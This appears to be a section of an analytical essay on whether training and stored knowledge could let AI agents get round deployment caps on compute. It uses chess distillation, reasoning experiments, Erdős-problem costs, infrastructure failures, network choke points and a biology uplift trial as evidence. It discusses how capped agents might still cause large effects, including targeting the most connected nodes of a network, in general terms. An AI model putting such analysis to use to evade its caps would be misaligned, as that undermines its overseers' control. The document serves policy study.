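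The network also had trouble finishing games. In an overwhelmingly won position, many moves receive nearly the same top rating, so it could switch between winning plans and sometimes fail to win. When the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check the position and choose among them. The grandmaster rating therefore reflects a little live search in these positions.

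Playing without search can still take a lot of computation. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) put the distilled network's computation at 427 billion operations per move, because it has to run once for every legal move. A cap on total computation could stop a large network like this while allowing a small program to search thousands of positions.

Monroe and Chalmers then reduced the computation by designing a network around the geometry of the board, where two distant squares on the same diagonal may be more closely related than two neighbours. Their largest network has 243 million parameters and runs once per move, using 12.8 billion operations, about a thirtieth as many as the earlier network. It matched the earlier network on puzzles and played slightly better, with a rating of 2347. Running it once for each legal move raised the rating to 2385.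 This closed only a fifth of the earlier network's gap to its teacher, Stockfish, whose rating in the earlier tournament was still about 330 points higher.

The new network's strength came from earlier search. It learned from 500 million games that an older network had played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. At about 200 moves a game, this comes to some 60 trillion searched positions, none of which would count toward a cap on the finished player.

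Recall can occasionally do better than a long live search. In one game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break down. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the game as an easy win, but it ended in a draw. Given the critical position, a network built by Monroe and Chalmers picked the only move that saves the game and rated a draw as by far the most likely result, without looking ahead. Monroe and Chalmers chose the example to show what their network does well, and in most positions the ratings favour the programs that search.

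### Exchange rates for language models

A language model can search by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making several attempts at the same problem. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested whether more pretraining reduces the need for this. The researchers took saved versions from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-2, an openly published family of models. They gave each version arithmetic word problems along with a worked solution containing a deliberate error. After the solution, they added the word "Wait," as a cue to keep reasoning, and they added it twice so that the weaker versions could catch up with the stronger ones.

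For the 32-billion-parameter model, versions with more pretraining needed less inference compute to solve the same number of problems. This agrees with the result for Hex, but it comes from one set of school-level problems, and the researchers left out one version as an outlier. They drew trend lines but did not state how much inference compute a given amount of pretraining saves.

Their formulas do show how much more computation training takes than a single use. They estimate training computation as 6nt, where n is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens, and inference computation as 2nw, where w is the number of words generated. Training therefore takes 3t/w times as much computation as one answer, whatever the size of the model. With 4.8 trillion training tokens and answers of 500 words, that is about 29 billion answers. Once a model has given that many, training accounts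 for at most half of the total computation.

An estimate of the exchange rate itself comes from Villalobos and Atkinson in 2023. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects by the research institute Epoch AI, uses their figure, which is that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute can stand in for about ten times as much training. The rate for Hex, 15 to 10, lies inside this range. Read in the other direction, the estimate gives the extra training needed to make up for a cap:

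| Cut in inference compute | Extra training if 10× inference replaces 10× training | At the rate for Hex | If 100× inference replaces 10× training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10× | 7× | 3× |
| 100-fold | 100× | 50× | 10× |
| 225-fold | 225× | 100× | 15× |

According to *GATE*, Villalobos and Atkinson also found that most single techniques, such as pruning parameters that contribute little or making repeated attempts, can shift the balance between training and inference compute by at most a factor of 10 to 100 before performance suffers. Combining several techniques rarely shifts it by more than a few factors of ten. If the same bounds apply when training replaces inference, more training probably couldn't make up for a cap that cut inference compute a millionfold. But the estimate predates models trained to reason at length before answering, so its numbers are a historical starting point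 for current systems.

### When more attempts beat more training

More recent work has focused on the opposite trade, using less compute in training and more on each use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports a 2024 result by Snell and colleagues that smaller models could outperform larger ones on difficult reasoning problems if they used their inference compute well. The survey adds that such gains depend on the task and on how the system searches and checks its answers. A deployment cap would remove much of the advantage of a small model that relies on these gains.

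Developers who plan for many attempts may also train differently. The usual recipe chooses the model size and amount of text that give the best performance for a given amount of training computation. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the computation used by repeated attempts, and finds that developers should train smaller models on far more text than the recipe suggests. Under a cap on computation, a model a tenth of the size can make about ten times as many attempts, whereas a cap on tokens gives both models the same number. A cap on computation may therefore permit much more search after the operator changes models.

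Training can also make each additional attempt more useful. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a simplified model in which some problems are much harder than others and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. The proportion of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^−b. The exponent b grows with training until it reaches a limit set by the difficulty of the hardest problems. Levi concludes that a developer should spend on training until b is close to its limit, and on attempts after that.

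Suppose that b is 1 for a lightly trained system and 2 for a well trained one, and that nothing else differs between them. With 100 attempts, the first fails on 1% of problems and the second on 0.01%. A cap of ten attempts raises these rates to 10% and 1%. The well trained system now does as well with ten attempts as the other did with 100, so training has made up for the cap. But the cap multiplied its failure rate by 100, compared with ten for the lightly trained system. Limiting live search can therefore greatly increase how often even a well trained model fails.

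Perfect checkers are rare outside mathematics and programming. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) studied a system that generates several answers and lets an imperfect judge choose one. Generating more answers keeps reducing the error if the judge's standard is close to the truth. If the standard is far off, the error falls only up to a point and then rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that the judge rates highly. They saw a similar optimum when they tested small open models on school mathematics. A cap on attempts could even improve a system whose judge is far off.

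They also worked out when extra answers reduce the error more than extra training data would. Extra answers have this advantage only with a good judge, and the advantage shrinks as the task becomes harder. This supports the objection to deployment caps in one respect, since the live search that a cap removes may have added little on hard tasks with poor feedback.

### From games to open-ended action

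The games in these experiments have fixed rules, and a program can determine who won with almost no computation. AlphaZero can start with random play and go on to beat the best human players because it gets a clear result from every game it plays against itself. More training means more search and more discoveries. Stockfish could likewise rate 15 billion moves because each took a twentieth of a second.

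Nobody can rate most real-world actions that quickly, and a computer can't rerun a clinical trial. A developer who wanted to make up for a tighter cap with a hundred times as much training might have enough computers but too few examples. More computation would help the model make better use of what people have already recorded, but it wouldn't supply the results of experiments nobody has run. Ruoss and colleagues similarly note that distillation needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a student that far exceeds it.

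An agent searching live also gets little feedback, because it can't easily test its plans. For such tasks, the share of the work that people did before training began may matter more than the exchange rate between training and inference, and none of these experiments varied that share. Software is closer to a game because a program either runs or fails within seconds, so a rate like the one for Hex is more likely to apply to software than to medicine or politics.

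Ratings and test scores are also averages, while a cap meant to prevent disasters has to stop particular actions. A chess player can make occasional mistakes and still win most of its games, but a plan with 40 steps that all have to succeed fails after one mistake. If an agent working from memory gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the plan 67% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the plan only 13% of the time. Checking and correcting each step takes live search, which a deployment cap does limit.

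## Experiments on combining stored facts into new findings

A network that plays chess without looking ahead relies on answers that an earlier search found. A language model also holds facts that nobody has put together, such as the digits of a lock combination scattered across four documents. Recalling each fact takes little compute but doesn't show how the facts fit together, so a deployed agent still has to search for that within its resource cap.

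### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in his 1986 essay "Undiscovered Public Knowledge" that published articles jointly contain findings nobody has noticed. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* explains that when some articles linked A to B and others linked B to C, Swanson treated the unexamined link between A and C as a possible new hypothesis.

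Swanson's best-known case concerns Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes go into spasm. In *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. No citations or other bibliographic clues pointed to the connection. Together, the articles suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed. In 1988 researchers at Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial with 32 patients and concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. Swanson cited the trial in a letter as support for his method.

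Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a ten-year update of the essay, call two sets of articles complementary if together they reveal something useful that neither reveals alone. They were most interested in complementary sets that don't cite each other and that no other article cites together. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, used computer searches to repeat the fish oil discovery. They already knew which connection they were looking for, so their success is weak evidence of how much work it takes to find it for the first time.

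Specialists can miss such a connection partly because there are so many pairs of facts to check. A store of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million facts make about 500 billion. Adding one more fact creates a million new pairs, and the work of recording that fact doesn't include checking them.

Suppose an agent could judge, for a hundredth of a cent, whether a pair is promising. Judging all 500 billion pairs would cost $50 million. The five-dollar budget in Ye and Tan's example would cover 50,000, or one in ten million.

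An agent with a goal can judge far fewer pairs. If one member of the pair has to be Raynaud's syndrome, only a million pairs remain, and judging them costs $100. If the agent can follow links from each fact to 100 others, two steps lead to at most 10,000 candidates, which cost $1 to judge. A cap therefore does little to prevent new findings when the goal fixes one member of the pair and the links are easy to follow. But people are also most likely to have checked those combinations already.

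### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Following links between stored facts takes few resources only if the model can retrieve a fact from whichever end the search reaches first. Researchers have tested this by making models answer without writing out intermediate steps. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and later work has revised the results.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They wrote each fact in 30 different ways and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, which means they gave it a further, shorter round of training on them. When the sentences put the description first, the model could give the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put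 the name first, it could give the description from the name 50% of the time, but never the name from the description. In that last test, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

A similar gap appeared with real people. GPT-4 named a famous person's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it named the famous child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. The models did not have this problem when the fact was in the prompt.

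Swanson's kind of search often needs the reversed lookup. Someone starting from Raynaud's wants to know which foods improve circulation, while an article on fish oil is likely to name the food first. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this kind of lookup on models trained with synthetic data in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), the series that includes their capacity measurements. The models were good at retrieving a given person's attributes, but they struggled to say whether an attribute was odd or even, or to compare two people, unless both their training and their answers included written reasoning. They found the person from the attribute virtually 0% of the time.

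Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions with the same total computation as ordinary training. A developer can therefore use computation during training to enable reversed lookups.

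Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models could combine two facts learned separately. They invented 693 trios, such as Russ, his spouse Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a city called Showing, and fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the trios, they also trained the models on the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) to teach them how such questions work. They then asked the combined question about the other 243. The models answered well when they could write out the middle step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

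The models did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when the prompt contained both. A model could also combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. For example, Llama 3 8B learned a fictional person's favourite programming language and then had to name the language's creator. It correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts and about 65% of those about the real ones, but only about 20% of the combined questions. If it had always combined the facts it held, it would have answered about 64% of them correctly.

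A model may answer a real-world question correctly without combining any facts, because the combined answer may already appear in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training.

Later work traces the failures to how training stores facts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model trained separately on A→B and B→C cannot go directly from A to C. But *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) shows that training the model on the trivial extra task of mapping each middle item to itself restores the ability in synthetic tests. According to *Why Knowing Both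 Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the lower layers of a network can identify the middle item correctly while the upper layers have learned only to output it. Training the network to reuse the same circuitry for both steps helps considerably. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) finds that newly taught facts, if stored in the right form, combine more often than facts the model already knew.

Newer models also do better without any such treatment. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on real-world facts with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, while Claude Opus 4, an older model, answered 31% and 7%. Both models have since had successors, so these figures are probably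 out of date too.

The failures matter less for a capped agent than they seem to, because most agents can write out their reasoning, and stating an intermediate fact takes only a few dozen tokens. At 50 tokens per fact, a cap of 100,000 tokens allows 2,000 such steps. The test questions also specify which links to follow, first to the spouse and then to the birthplace. Swanson had to work out that changes in the blood were the link worth following, and none of these experiments measured the resources needed to do that.

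### Why well-read models found so few new connections

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, given how much they knew, had apparently made no major discovery, even though tens of millions of people had used them seriously by 2025. The essayist Gwern suggests two reasons in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). A model's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. It also runs only when someone gives it a task, whereas a person's mind keeps working in the background and sometimes connects things that seemed unrelated.

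Gwern proposes giving models a background process:

1. Pick two stored facts at random.
2. Have one model look for a connection that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model judge whether the connection is new, coherent and useful.
4. Add the good ones to the store, so that later rounds can combine them with other facts.

Almost every pair would yield nothing useful, and Gwern calls the expense a "daydreaming tax". Extrapolating from the human example, Gwern roughly guesses that it could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, but no experiment supports this figure. Few customers would pay that much for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects developers to run expensive models this way and train cheap ones on what they find. If so, the cheap models would learn the combinations as well as the facts.

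The proposal assumes that models can recognise a good connection between two ideas when given both. The software developer Sean Goedecke, who had been trying to build a similar process, gave pairs of ideas to models including o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 and asked what connected them. The results were poor, so checking more pairs with those models might have produced mostly weak ideas.

The claim that models make no discoveries no longer holds, at least in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a nearly 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found the disproof during an evaluation on open problems. It did so without a background process like Gwern's, but someone had given it the problem and paid for the attempt.

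Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine quotes Bloom's early hope that modern techniques, many unknown to Erdős, could solve the more obscure ones. This resembles Swanson's situation, since the problem and the technique are both public but nobody has applied the technique to the problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), say that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were of this kind. They say mathematicians had forgotten these problems, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known methods. They consider the unit distance result and a few others far more significant.

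Failures also outnumber the announced successes. In early 2026, The Decoder described a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems in which only 1% to 2% had succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

### What it costs to solve an open problem

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to measure success and cost together. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, so no model could succeed by recalling a published solution. Each was important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a cap of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline.

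A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs roughly $10,000.

Astra's actual budget was larger than intended. OpenAI had not yet published prices for Astra, so the software calculated its costs at an older model's rates, which were about half the true ones. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually used $545 to $572. With the extra budget, Astra found one more solution, at $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score.

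Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
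| 126 | Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, or 2% of the total. The rest went on failed attempts, including all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures. Someone who reads only that Astra solved problem 548 for $363 would greatly underestimate the cost of the search.

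A cap would have worked better on some problems than on others. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every attempt for less than $300, so a $300 cap would not have stopped it, while a $40 cap would have stopped all ten attempts. Problems 548 and 571 each needed more than $300 and were each solved in only one attempt out of three. For problems like these, the number of attempts matters as much as the budget for each. An operator who caps every run at $700 but allows a hundred runs has allowed up to $70,000 in total spending.

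Training also changed the outcome. All five models had the same $300 limit and the same library, though a budget miscount let Astra spend somewhat more. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its success on them was not luck. The other four models failed on both, but each had only one try. Some of the difference may come from skill at writing Lean rather than at finding proofs.

Writing the Lean proof can be a large task. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that Lean's library lacked. The benchmark's costs include writing the Lean proof, so they overstate the cost of finding an idea.

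OpenAI has reported lower costs for proofs written in ordinary prose. It published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens. That averages $200 per solution, but OpenAI selected the solutions.

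In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. It estimated that an average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group counts as one solved problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. If failed attempts took as much computation as successful ones, the total including failures was equivalent to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per solved problem.

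Mathematicians had not checked many of these results when they appeared. Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who says claims that a single agent solved problems from one prompt are unverified until others can use the model. The release did include Lean proofs for some results and solutions to many of the problems in Bloom's selection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, up from five at the start of September.

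### What the agent inherits and what it pays for

In these experiments the agent started with the definitions, the known techniques, the partial results, the proof-checking software and the question itself. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and they cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who considers finding the right statement often harder than proving it. Erdős and others had judged these questions worth asking, and Bloom picked out the most promising. In Swanson's terms, they had fixed one end of the search before the agent used any resources.

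The agent used resources on choosing which techniques to combine, on dead ends and on checking the result. Checking took few resources with Lean, whereas testing the fish oil hypothesis required a trial with 32 patients.

This division changes once somebody publishes a solution, as happened with the SHA-1 collision. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. Astra's proof is a counting argument that Adamczewski and Bloom summarise in one paragraph. A model that learns the proof in training could reproduce it for a few cents. Epoch AI therefore plans to exclude problems solved before a model's knowledge cutoff, although as of late October no model it had tested had a cutoff after June 2026.

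## What public records and human trials show about knowledge of fragile systems

A valid proof holds everywhere and software can check it, but much of what matters about power grids, computer networks and laboratories varies by place and date, and some of it is unwritten. Whether an agent could have a large effect on such a system within a small budget therefore depends on what public documents contain and what someone can do after reading them.

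### Accidents as a kind of search

A large technical system runs under slightly different conditions every day, and on nearly all of those days its operators learn nothing about how it might collapse. Occasionally several ordinary faults coincide and it does collapse. Investigators then work out which faults mattered and publish an explanation. This process reveals dependencies that people had overlooked, although nobody intends it as a search. Later readers can learn about them from the explanation without suffering the harm that the accident's victims did.

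On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. The American president and the Canadian prime minister ordered an inquiry the next day, and it took more than seven months. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) identifies four groups of causes. FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, had not understood how unstable the voltage around Cleveland and Akron could become. Its operators did not notice the grid's condition getting worse, partly because their monitoring tools had failed. The company had also let trees grow too close to its lines, and three major lines went out of service after touching them. The regional organisations that oversee the grid gave too little help as conditions worsened.

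The trees are evidence for the objection's first premise, that some actions that use few resources have very large effects, or at least that some small causes do. The Task Force adds that large outages happen more often than they would under a normal distribution (a bell curve). A grid can usually withstand one or two failures, but several may bring it down unless operators readjust it in between. No single tree could have caused the 2003 blackout without the other failures that afternoon.

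Most of these lessons had been published before the 2003 blackout. The Task Force compared the blackout with seven earlier outages and near misses, going back to 1965. Lines had sagged into trees in 1977 and in July and August 1996, and earlier investigators had recommended paying special attention to trees after a good growing season. But NERC, the industry body that set reliability standards, had no effective way to track whether anyone followed such recommendations, and it could not enforce its standards. The two governments did follow up after 2003. The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Happened?* lists a final report, issued in October 2006, on carrying out the Task Force's recommendations.

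Publishing a lesson therefore doesn't remove the weakness it describes. A general lesson from an old inquiry can stay true for decades, and a language model that has learned from such inquiries starts with knowledge that cost other people billions of dollars.

### Faults that no longer exist

Specific faults can disappear much faster. On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, according to TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024). Jena and Pinnick (2024), in *A Closer Look at CrowdStrike and the Enterprise Security Wake-Up Call*, put the estimated cost at over $5 billion, or about $600 per computer.

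CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the company's program, one of which expected 21 inputs while the other supplied only 20. The company's tests and first updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July, one of the new instructions required a particular value for that input. The program tried to read an entry that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

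The miscount had been in the program since February, and several layers of testing had missed it. CrowdStrike prepared repairs within days of the crash that exposed it. The company's analysis, published on 6 August, said that this exact scenario was "now incapable of recurring". A model that has learned about the miscount has accurate knowledge but can no longer exploit it, just as a password thief can't use an old table after salting.

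The general lesson has lasted longer than the fault. CrowdStrike decided to release future updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and widening the group only if nothing goes wrong. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gave banks and other firms similar advice and told them it was valuable to find single points of failure. According to the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*, firms with detailed maps of their suppliers, and of their suppliers' suppliers, could quickly see how the outage would affect them. Firms draw up these maps for their own use, so an outsider reading published reports wouldn't have had the knowledge that helped most on the day.

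Owners have good reason to repair a fault before they publish its details, so the specific faults that inquiries describe tend to have been fixed already. But the Logjam attack showed that owners don't always repair a fault completely. How soon knowledge of a fault stops being useful depends on how thoroughly people repair it.

### Choke points

Accidents are a poor sample of what could go wrong, because most begin with failures that nobody chose. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) showed that chosen failures can do more damage in scale-free networks, where most nodes have few links and a small number have very many. The networks held together after losing a large share of their nodes at random, but broke up quickly when the most connected nodes were removed first.

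*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, collects figures from several earlier studies on how many nodes a network can lose before it breaks apart. A map of the internet broke apart when about 3% of its nodes, the most connected ones, were removed. For a sample of 325,729 web pages, the figure was 6.7%. Food webs, in which the nodes are species, broke apart after losing about 20% of their species if the best connected went first, compared with about 95% if species disappeared at random.

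If 3% of nodes are choke points, a single random failure misses them 97% of the time, so a history of random failures would contain few of the worst cases. The general finding that the most connected nodes matter most partly fills this gap, but it doesn't provide a map of any particular network. The number of nodes to remove can also be large, since 6.7% of the web sample is almost 22,000 pages. Knowing which nodes matter would let an agent do more damage with each removal, but an agent with a small budget would still run out long before it had removed enough of them.

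Counting links may also identify the wrong nodes. When one line in a power grid fails, electricity immediately shifts to the remaining lines, so a line's importance depends on how much power is flowing where. During the August 1996 blackout on the West Coast, two lightly loaded lines failed first. For the next hour, operators did not know that the grid was no longer secure, because nobody had done new studies for those conditions. They needed new calculations even though they had far more local data than any outsider. Outdated data are a further problem for a model, whose training text is usually months old. In 2003, the Task Force found, one of the regional organisations overseeing the grid failed to spot a dangerous condition because its data were not current.

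The grid's operators also affect the outcome. On 2 July 1996 a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and the resulting blackout affected 2 million people. Similar conditions returned the next day, but an operator contained the problem by cutting off some of the demand. No one could have predicted these different results from a description of the grid written in advance.

### A method without a map

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in marketing, in which a company wants to give free samples to a few people so that word of mouth carries the product as far as possible. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) proved that choosing the best group is NP-hard in several standard models of how influence spreads. This means no known method finds the best group in every network within a practical time, and most computer scientists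 believe none exists. Choosing the people with the most contacts is generally not best, since their contacts may overlap.

Kempe and colleagues also proved that a simple greedy method does well. It chooses the person who would reach the most others, then keeps adding whoever would increase that reach the most until the samples run out. The resulting group is certain to reach at least about 63% as many people as the best possible group, apart from small errors in estimating the reach.

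The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a person adds no more reach to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Suppose the company has k samples and the best group would reach 1,000 people. At every step, some person can close at least 1/k of the gap between the reach so far and 1,000. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original 1,000. That fraction is below 1/e, or about 37%, so the chosen group reaches at least 63% of the 1,000.

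For ten samples and a network of 1,000 people, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups. The greedy method estimates the reach of fewer than 10,000 groups. A cap of a million estimates would prevent an agent from checking every group, but it would have no effect on an agent that knew the greedy method. That method fits in two sentences and has been public since 2003. Earlier search by mathematicians has replaced almost all of the search the agent would otherwise have to do.

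Training doesn't give the agent the network itself. The method needs a map of who influences whom, and how strongly, and the 63% guarantee doesn't cover a network that differs from the map. Collecting the map takes surveys, records or a large number of online requests, all of which can count toward a deployment cap. The guarantee also requires diminishing returns. A grid that withstands two failures but collapses at the third doesn't meet this condition, because the third failure adds more damage than the first two. A proven method from one field may therefore be unreliable in another, even when both fields describe their problems as networks.

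### Public maps

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had to decide quickly which maps and location data to keep on government websites. John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government, examined the problem in *Mapping the Risks* (2004). They compared the information an attacker would need with what federal agencies published. For each source, they asked whether it would help someone plan an attack and whether the same information was available elsewhere. They also proposed that officials weigh any gain in security against what the public would lose.

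RAND researchers looked at 629 federal data sets. About 6% of those they sampled were potentially useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or six at most, were both useful and unique, and those have since been removed, according to Nextgov's *Rand* (2004). RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) reports that the search also found more than 300 other sources of similar information, including companies, universities, and state and foreign governments.

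RAND concluded that withholding a federal source may bring little or no security if other sources offer the same information. Restrictions also burden the many public bodies and businesses that use the data. In the study's brief, quoted in beSpacific's *Data on Gov't Websites Does Not Pose Security Risk*, RAND acknowledges that public data could help someone select and locate a target, but expects attackers to need more reliable and detailed information than the data provide.

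This is evidence that the public record lacks the local details an action requires, at least for maps in 2004. It is weaker evidence about what a language model could do with the same material, because the researchers deliberately left out sensitive information that someone might create by combining sources. The 629 data sets form 197,506 pairs, and reviewing the sources one at a time would miss a connection of the kind Swanson found.

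The uniqueness of information also matters less for a data cap than for an official's decision about what to publish. An official who takes one copy off a website achieves little when 300 others remain. A developer who filters hazardous text from training data can try to remove every copy, although an agent with web access may still find one.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much written knowledge helps people with hands-on work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

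The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory and worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff gave them goals but no procedures. The only training they received was in safety and, for four hours before random assignment, in using language models. The researchers who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

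Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Both groups could search the written record online, so the trial measures what a model adds to that record, not how much the record itself helps. The low success rate in both groups is better evidence of how much a beginner can do after reading. In a companion survey, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the sequence. They overestimated both what beginners could learn from the internet and how much a model would add.

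The comparison between the groups is much less certain. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it. The probability that it helped at all is about 85% under this model.

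Other results also point to a modest benefit. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The eight-week limit was in effect a deployment cap on the participants' time. Stored knowledge seems to have shortened some of the work, but the cap still stopped about 19 out of 20 people from completing the core sequence.

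### Tacit knowledge and its limits as an explanation

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. A biologist may see that cells are unhealthy without being able to list the signs. A model can't learn from text what nobody wrote down. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. A model trained on enough video might learn some of this knowledge, but the person following its advice would still have to practise.

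Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the failures. Cell culture depends on it heavily, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Another task, which involved assembling pieces of DNA, was hard partly because it required exact written information. The models gave poor help with it, often producing wrong sequences and recommending wrong materials. Even if recalling a result uses almost no resources, as the fourth premise of the objection holds, the result is of little use to someone who can't tell whether it is right.

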